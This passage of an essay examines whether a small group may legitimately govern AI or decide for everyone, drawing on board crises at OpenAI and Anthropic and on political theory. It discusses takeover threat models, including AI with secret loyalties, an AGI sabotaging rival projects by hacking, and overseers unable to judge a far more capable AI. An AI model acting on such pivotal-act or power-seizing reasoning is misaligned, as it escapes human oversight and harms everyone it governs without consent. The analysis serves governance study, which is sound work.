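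No rule barred the Philadelphia delegates from holding office under the constitution they wrote. George Washington became president, and James Madison entered the House of Representatives, where he introduced the amendments that the constitution's critics had been promised. The convention may have given the presidency more power because the delegates expected Washington to hold it, but the new government benefited from their experience.

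A total ban would be especially harmful for a body on AI, because few people may understand both the charter and the systems it governs. A narrower rule would bar the body's members for five years from any office that commands AI systems or awards licences. They could still give evidence, train their successors and sit as a small minority in a larger assembly. The rule should also bar them from jobs with companies that gained from their decisions, since a salary could tempt them more than a seat.

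### Boards with nobody above them

These questions already arise on nonprofit boards. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, has served on many of them. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, he remarks on how strange he has found the people who formally control nonprofits.

Nonprofit boards are strange partly because they lack the pressures that company boards face. Shareholders can vote out a company's directors, and falling profits give them a reason to. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors. They usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so they depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the organisation. *How to structure a non profit board* summarises Karnofsky's view that a board's main job is narrow governance, as a check on the organisation's leadership.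 Such a board can do almost nothing for years and then face a decision on which the organisation's future depends.

A reader quoted in *Nonprofit boards are weird*, an online discussion of the essay, objected that boards aren't the only check, because large funders of small organisations investigate them thoroughly and have enormous power. The reader also noted that chief executives often appoint the directors meant to supervise them. Both points are reasonable, but funders make the body accountable to themselves, and other people may need protection from those funders.

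### OpenAI's board and the dismissal that failed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, chose its own members, and had a stated duty to put humanity ahead of investors. It could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

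A law firm later reviewed the events for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the dismissal was legally valid, but it failed because the directors couldn't make anyone work for his successor, and an AI company without its staff would have been worth little to humanity or to investors.

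Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, cite the crisis as evidence that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the money determines its agenda whatever its formal structure. They add that a board can't adequately represent the people whose lives the technology will change. They probably overstate the influence of money. Microsoft had no vote to restore Altman, and its offer worked because the staff were willing to accept it and the directors had given them little reason to refuse. A board that had published its evidence and arranged for a credible successor might have kept more of the staff, though one case can't show how many.

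The staff may also have been right. If the directors had made a rash decision, the refusal to comply was a useful check on a board that no outsider could remove. But those who refused had a financial stake in the result, and nobody else affected by OpenAI's work had comparable influence.

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The Foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee could halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors had to consider only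 the mission.

Most of the same people sat on both boards, however, so the Foundation's directors would largely have been supervising themselves. The two attorneys general are more independent. They can enforce a charity's purposes in court on the public's behalf, which makes them surrogates in Rubenstein's sense, but only the voters of two American states can remove them. US charities also have to disclose their directors' names and pay each year, but they don't have to explain in those filings why a board dismissed somebody or let a model go ahead.

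### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic tried to separate control from financial interest by announcing a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A special class of shares lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and that number was due to rise in stages to a majority. By May 2025 the trust had chosen two of the five directors.

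The trust arrangement protects against personal interest better than OpenAI's did in 2023, when the chief executive sat on the board that was supposed to judge him. It protects less against group interest, because trustees who elect their own successors can keep choosing people who think like them. The trust's power is also indirect. It gets advance notice of some major decisions, but if it objects to the release of a model, its remedy is to change the directors, and the model may be out before that happens.

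A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a way to correct an experimental design, which is a fair reason for shareholders to have that power. But its announcement didn't say how large the majority had to be, and Anthropic didn't publish the trust agreement at the time. In its first two years the trust announced appointments but no removals, so it had no public test like the one OpenAI's board failed.

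### Powers that others can refuse to obey

Both arrangements rely on people to carry out the decisions, so people who can leave have an informal veto. For example, if the trust replaced Anthropic's directors and the new directors dismissed the chief executive, the staff could still leave and the investors could fund them elsewhere.

A body that expects to dismiss someone can prepare for the staff departures that may follow. It can agree beforehand on the grounds for removal, name an acting successor, and have an outside investigator ready to publish the main evidence within days. Staff contracts could delay any gain from a share sale until the investigation ended. Staff could still leave, but these steps would give them a reason to wait.

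If AI systems did most of OpenAI's work and obeyed the board, 700 departures might hardly matter. The board could then use its formal powers as written, including its power to dismiss an honest executive who had refused to break the law. AI could remove staff as a check on a board, just as it could remove workers and soldiers as a check on rulers.

Outsiders would then need a sanction that takes effect without anyone's cooperation. The systems could accept the body's orders for only 90 days at a time and return to a safe, limited mode unless an outside assembly renewed its authority. If the body broke its mandate, the assembly could remove it from power by doing nothing. Members would have to give up control of the renewal mechanism before they knew whether they would want to defy it, and engineers would have to make sure members couldn't change it later.

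## Whether a small group can be entitled to decide for everyone

A small group that let an outside assembly end its power would still owe the world an explanation of what right it had to take that power. In the same way, if a stranger moved into your house while you were away, you would want to know what right he had to move in, even if he published his accounts, let a neighbour inspect the rooms, and promised to leave if the street voted against him.

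Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, split the right to rule into two parts. An institution must be morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them, and those people must have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who agreed to her chess club's rules has such a reason even if she finds one of them silly.

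An advisory body doesn't claim the right to decide for everyone, because anyone may ignore its advice. A drafting body comes closer to claiming it, since its text will bind people if it passes, and a deciding body claims the right in full.

### Consent

Agreement is the most familiar basis for authority. A drafting body can get it through ratification, provided people are free to refuse. David Hume argued in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A country that signs an AI charter because it would otherwise lose access to the technology is in much the same position. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about the World Trade Organization, arguing that a weak democracy hardly joins voluntarily when staying out would harm it so much.

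A deciding body couldn't ask eight billion people for their consent, so it would have to rely on governments to give it for them. But a government that systematically abuses its citizens can't pass on a right to rule that it doesn't have, and requiring every state's agreement would give each tyranny a veto. The consent of democracies gives the body a stronger claim to legitimacy, though their governments answer to their own voters and not to the foreigners a decision affects.

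AI could also make it easier to manufacture consent. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that a person's consent might then count only if she had her own qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved the deal. A body that controlled the best AI and won 90 per cent of the vote in a world referendum would still have to show that the voters had advice it didn't control.

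### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that, whether or not you have agreed to it, an authority is legitimate for you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by relying on your own judgement. If you want your child to recover and the pharmacist knows the right dose, you should give that dose even if it looks too small to you.

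Suppose AI companies are right 80 per cent of the time about whether a new system is safe to train, and the body's inspectors are right 95 per cent of the time. The companies already have reason to avoid killing everybody, themselves included, and they would be more likely to avoid it if they obeyed the inspectors. On Raz's account, the inspectors would have authority even over a company that never agreed to it.

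That authority would cover only the subjects on which the inspectors do better. They may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a digital mind should vote. Raz also accepted that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

To follow an authority on these grounds, you need to be able to check its record, but not to understand its reasoning. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI that governs people, but thinks it gets harder as the AI outstrips them. Permanent decisions by humans raise a simpler problem. A body that divides the galaxies forever does it only once, so it would have no record of such decisions to check.

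### Expertise and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to govern. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dietitian may know what her neighbor should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to throw out his food.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2016. It let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely offenders are to commit another crime, but ruled that the score could not determine the sentence. An advisory body also informs decisions without making them, so Estlund's argument doesn't count against it.

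Estlund requires anyone who wants authority over others to justify it in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. This excludes plainly unreasonable views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, so people who hold them can't veto a government. But qualified people can still disagree about who is wise. A utilitarian, a Catholic bishop and a Confucian scholar might each pick a different board of nine, and none of them would have to accept that another's board knew best. The political scientist Robert Dahl also doubted that any identifiable group had ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to rule as guardians.

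A group of altruists therefore can't justify ruling by pointing to its own good judgement, even if that judgement is good. The weak point in Estlund's account is that somebody has to decide which objections are qualified, and a deciding body could dismiss its critics as unreasonable. A drafting body mostly avoids this problem, since voters can reject its text without proving that their reasons are good enough.

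### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience, so people who decide for others tend to neglect those others' interests without noticing. Giving everyone an equal vote shows publicly that nobody's judgement counts for less.

On Christiano's account, nine people wrong the other eight billion by governing them, even if they govern well. Choosing the nine by lottery would give everyone an equal chance of power, but those not chosen would have no say after the draw. A drafting body can meet Christiano's requirements much more easily by putting its text to a one-person, one-vote referendum.

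Bostrom and colleagues point out that if digital minds can copy themselves, a democracy must deny equal votes to some minds that are relevantly like human beings, restrict the creation of new minds, or let people gain votes by paying for copies.

One version of the first option divides a parent's vote among itself and its descendants. If a digital person with one vote made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. That would stop anyone from gaining voting power by copying themselves, but it is hard to call votes equal when their weight depends on how often a mind's ancestors copied themselves.

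### Power in kind hands

Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that you are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Pettit would therefore object to a small group with uncontrolled power to decide for everyone, even if all its members were good people and it had done nothing wrong.

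An advisory body doesn't dominate anyone unless a powerful patron obeys it blindly. A drafting body dominates people if it can punish them for refusing. A deciding body could reduce its domination by letting outsiders remove it. But if your country had no vote in the assembly that could remove it, both the body and the assembly would have power over you that you couldn't control.

Pettit argues that a state can meet this standard, even though its army could turn on its citizens, because state power doesn't dominate people who share equally in controlling it. That control is imperfect in every state, but people outside a small group would have no control over it if its AI systems were stronger than everyone else combined and always obeyed the group.

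### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane think it is unrealistic to require global institutions to be democratic. A world democracy would need an organised world public, a free press and institutions that protect minorities. They also don't require full justice, because people disagree about what it is and need working institutions to make progress towards it. They propose a less demanding standard, which an advisory body could mostly meet by being honest and open.

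| Condition | Drafting body | Deciding body |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies that respect rights keep consenting | Passes if they ratify the text and can reconsider later | Fails unless states set it up and regularly reaffirm it |
| No persistent violation of the least controversial human rights | Depends on the text | Can pass, but not if it exposes everyone to a serious risk of death |
| Benefits people couldn't otherwise get, with no much better alternative available | Fairly easy to meet, since drafting is cheap | Hard to show if its own members judge the alternatives |
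| Conduct that matches its stated rules and goals | A single convention offers little evidence | Has no record when it starts |
| Reliable information for outsiders, who can also challenge the terms on which they judge it | Passes if it publishes its reasons and the options it rejected | Fails if it picks its own judges or keeps its reasons secret |

The human rights condition protects people from violence, slavery and starvation, but it covers only humans. A governing body could meet this condition even if companies under its rule owned billions of suffering digital minds.

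A group can easily fail the condition about conduct even when its cause is good. In the 1990s the United Nations let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN officials were accused of ignoring the UN's own rules for detecting such payments.

The last and most demanding condition is that outsiders must be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who judges the institution, by what standards and for whose benefit. Buchanan and Keohane include it because nobody yet knows what justice requires of global institutions, so an institution must be able to change its goals as people learn more. A body that made its own goals permanent would fail this condition, even if those goals were good.

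An institution that meets more of the conditions has a stronger claim to legitimacy. The consent of democracies is presumed necessary, but that presumption can be overridden. For example, if an institution tries to stop a democracy from fighting an unjust war, that democracy's objection doesn't make the institution illegitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard of legitimacy for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which don't try to monopolise force and need states to consent to their major actions. Keohane later adapted the standard to places without a strong government or a genuine democratic public. A deciding body that controlled a superintelligence would be stronger than any government, so even if it met every condition of the standard, it would need a separate justification for using force.

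### The argument from necessity

Buchanan and Keohane also allow an exception that a self-appointed group might try to use. An institution can fall short on one or two conditions and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, going without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults.

Nate Soares's argument that a small group must act if no competent worldwide collaboration exists is similar, though he writes about responsibility more than a right to rule. For it to justify drastic action, six things have to be true:

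1. Without drastic action, AGI will probably destroy the world.
2. No competent collective process will act in time.
3. The group is able to act.
4. The action will probably work, and preparing for it won't create a comparable danger.
5. Nothing milder would be enough.
6. The group will do only what the emergency requires and leave the shape of the future to a wider process.

The second premise, that no collective process will act in time, is especially easy to abuse because people who prepare in secret give governments no chance to prove them wrong.

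It also doesn't follow that a group has a duty to act just because it could and nobody else will. Buchanan and Keohane call this inference "duty dumping". It seems harmless when a passer-by sees a child drowning in a pond, since she plainly ought to help. But she can save the child without taking control of anyone else, whereas a group that shut down every rival AI project would use force against people who never accepted its authority.

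Even if all six premises are true, they justify a particular act but don't give the group a right to govern. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people agree that he may do this, that he owes the owner compensation, and that the cabin does not become his.

Bostrom and colleagues explain why an AI project would owe something similar. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well.

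In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator. Rost writes that he received full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost attributes such successes partly to limits on the dictator's advantage over everyone else, and to a community that expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A group with the only superintelligence might face neither restraint.

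### How preparing to act creates danger

People in AI safety call a drastic step that ends the danger from AI a "pivotal act". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, disputes the idea that preparing for one would be safe. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) discusses the plan of helping one AGI team shut down all the others by force, even if without violence. He thinks the arguments for this plan are flawed and that it harms the institutions that adopt it. In the online discussion of the piece, he says that a group would first have to build a project capable of such an act, which would cause fear and panic in other laboratories and institutions long before the act took place. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives the example of a laboratory that intends to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI.

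This could reverse the case for acting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the plan, and the plan has an even chance of cutting it to 5 per cent. If frightened rivals add no danger, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12.5 per cent on average. But if the preparations add 10 percentage points by provoking an attack or a more reckless race, the chance becomes 22.5 per cent, which is worse than having no plan.

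One reply to Critch was that these intentions do cause problems, but the question is what aiming for the act would achieve overall. That is fair, and if catastrophe were nearly certain otherwise, the fear might be worth causing. But anyone weighing this has to consider how others would react, and can't assume that the act will go as planned. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI develops fairly slowly, an early AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

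Other people would also have reason to fear the act if it succeeded. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied how AI could help a few people to seize power. Forethought summarises the three dangers they identify:

- Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to an institution.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to make a coup possible.

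The remedies include AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limits on what even senior executives can access, and military AI from several suppliers. But these measures would also stop an altruistic group that wanted to shut down everyone else's projects. If a laboratory's AI refuses to help its directors seize power, it should still refuse when they say they are doing it to save the world, because directors planning a coup could say the same.

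This is a real drawback if the emergency is genuine and nobody else can respond. It still seems worth accepting, since the groups that might want to seize power surely outnumber those that would need to and could be trusted to give it back. Governments can reduce the drawback by agreeing in advance on who may order an emergency shutdown. Bostrom and colleagues want policy to ensure that someone can stabilise the world if it would otherwise face catastrophe. They leave open who that should be. It could be an international authority with a narrow mandate.

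### Telling altruists from impostors

Suppose one in five groups that claim to act for humanity is sincere. All five would announce good intentions, so outsiders learn more from an offer that impostors would usually refuse. If 90 per cent of sincere groups would let hostile experts inspect their AI for secret loyalties, and only 10 per cent of impostors would, then a group that agrees to the inspection has a

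(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent

chance of being sincere. The chance for a group that refuses falls to about 3 per cent.

Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that refuses scrutiny to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an institution is breaking its rules, but they can easily see whether it answers questions about them. It also helps if many separate groups gather information, because insiders can't predict which scattered facts somebody will put together.

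Inspecting a group before it takes power cannot guarantee how it will act afterwards, since an impostor can behave perfectly until then and a sincere group may change. The best evidence is therefore what the group has made itself unable to do. If it has given the only keys to its data centres to three governments that distrust one another, outsiders can rely on that arrangement without knowing anyone's motives. A group that keeps the keys in case of an emergency may be sincere, but it is asking the rest of the world to take an enormous risk on its word.

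### What could authorise an AI laboratory

AI companies already make rules for people who had no part in choosing them, for instance when they decide which questions a system will answer. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) considers this kind of power in search engines, social media and generative AI. Lazar thinks the power must serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and belong to people with the authority to use it, but doesn't think we should simply eliminate it.

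A laboratory could meet the first two requirements by aiming to prevent catastrophe and consulting widely on its rules, but still have no authority. Its investors can authorise it to spend their money, its users can accept its terms of service, and a national government can license it to operate under national law, but none of them can authorise it to decide what happens to everybody else.

Forethought's note on AGI and world government, part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), suggests a partial remedy. If the first AGI project might become a world government, it should belong to a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary arrangements. Countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances that they will keep their sovereignty. The benefits would help compensate people for the risk, and the project would have a much better claim to decide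 for everyone than a company has, but people outside the coalition still wouldn't have authorised it.

Bostrom and colleagues approach the problem through the results they want. They look for criteria that people with very different values could accept, and arrange them under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** progress that is fast but safe, an ability to stabilise the world if necessary, and little chaos along the way.
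- **Allocation:** some benefit for everyone, enough continuity to limit sudden concentrations of power, and a small share of resources for any value that is cheap to satisfy and that few people oppose.
- **Population:** no mistreatment of digital minds, and coordinated decisions about how many to create.
- **Process:** wisdom and technical understanding, the ability to decide quickly, and rules that can adapt.

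The criterion about values that take few resources to satisfy would be a good minimum for any deciding body. In a very rich world, a tenth of a per cent of the economy might be enough to give everyone an excellent life, so whether the body gave anything would matter far more than whether it gave 1 per cent or 10.

However, the criteria don't establish who may decide. A wise and generous dictator could meet most of them, although the continuity criterion counts against concentrating so much power. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say that consent, participation and accountability may need rethinking once superintelligence exists, and that some of them may need stronger protection. A body could use the criteria to compare policies, but its authority would have to come from somewhere else.

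### Rulers far more capable than the ruled

Most theories of authority assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost considers a case where they don't: an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited job such as monitoring catastrophic risks. Humans can override the AI and must regularly renew its authority, and it is at least trying to do its job. Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions, and it fails four for reasons that redesigning the AI wouldn't remove.

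Better institutions might repair two of these failures. The first is the failure to leave lower authorities the decisions they can handle. Legislatures that saw the AI perform well would keep giving it more to do, and these democratic decisions could gradually leave little for democracy to decide. A court could enforce limits on the AI's job. The second is a lack of resilience, since a single AI is a single point of failure. Several AIs that check one another might fix that.

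Rost thinks that addressing the failures of legitimacy and freedom from domination will take new political theory. If the AI's reasoning was beyond any human mind, people couldn't judge its justifications even if they could see every step. In the COMPAS case, by contrast, the reasoning was hidden because the program's maker claimed it as a trade secret. Reformers usually deal with domination by replacing officials or rewriting rules, but here the power would come from the gap in ability between the AI and people.

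Present technology doesn't meet the remaining two conditions, accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the AI, though engineers might change that. But Rost warns that safeguards could all fail together. Legislators who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its governor and appoint someone else. But if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they couldn't judge its reasons, its answers or its results.

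Rost's argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. Rost also takes the conditions from democratic theories, and an AI ruler was always likely to fail those conditions. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, so failure wasn't guaranteed.

The analysis concerns rule by an AI, not by a human group. But if nine people had a superintelligent adviser and nobody else did, outsiders would be just as unable to judge the group's decisions. A human group can at least narrow the gap by giving its critics an equally capable system. The critics would need good reason to believe the system worked for them, since the group might have built it.

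### Common ground

An advisory body is open to few objections under any of these accounts, as long as it is honest and people remain free to ignore it. A drafting body can satisfy most of them if the people its text would bind can refuse it without serious harm to themselves.

The accounts disagree about whether a small group can be entitled to decide for everyone in an emergency. Raz's view could support the group's orders on a technical question where it has a proven record. Buchanan and Keohane's exception could apply to the group for a while if every alternative were terrible. Christiano and Pettit could perhaps excuse what the group did, but the people under its power would still lack an equal say or the freedom Pettit describes.

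None of the accounts entitles a small group to settle the future permanently. Future people can't consent, and nobody has a record of making permanent decisions well. Reasonable people disagree about what the future should contain, and a permanent settlement would leave later generations with no say or control. Even the argument from necessity applies only until the emergency ends. Nine people who happened to be able to stop a catastrophic training run might be right to stop it, but they would have no more right than anyone else to decide who owns other star systems.
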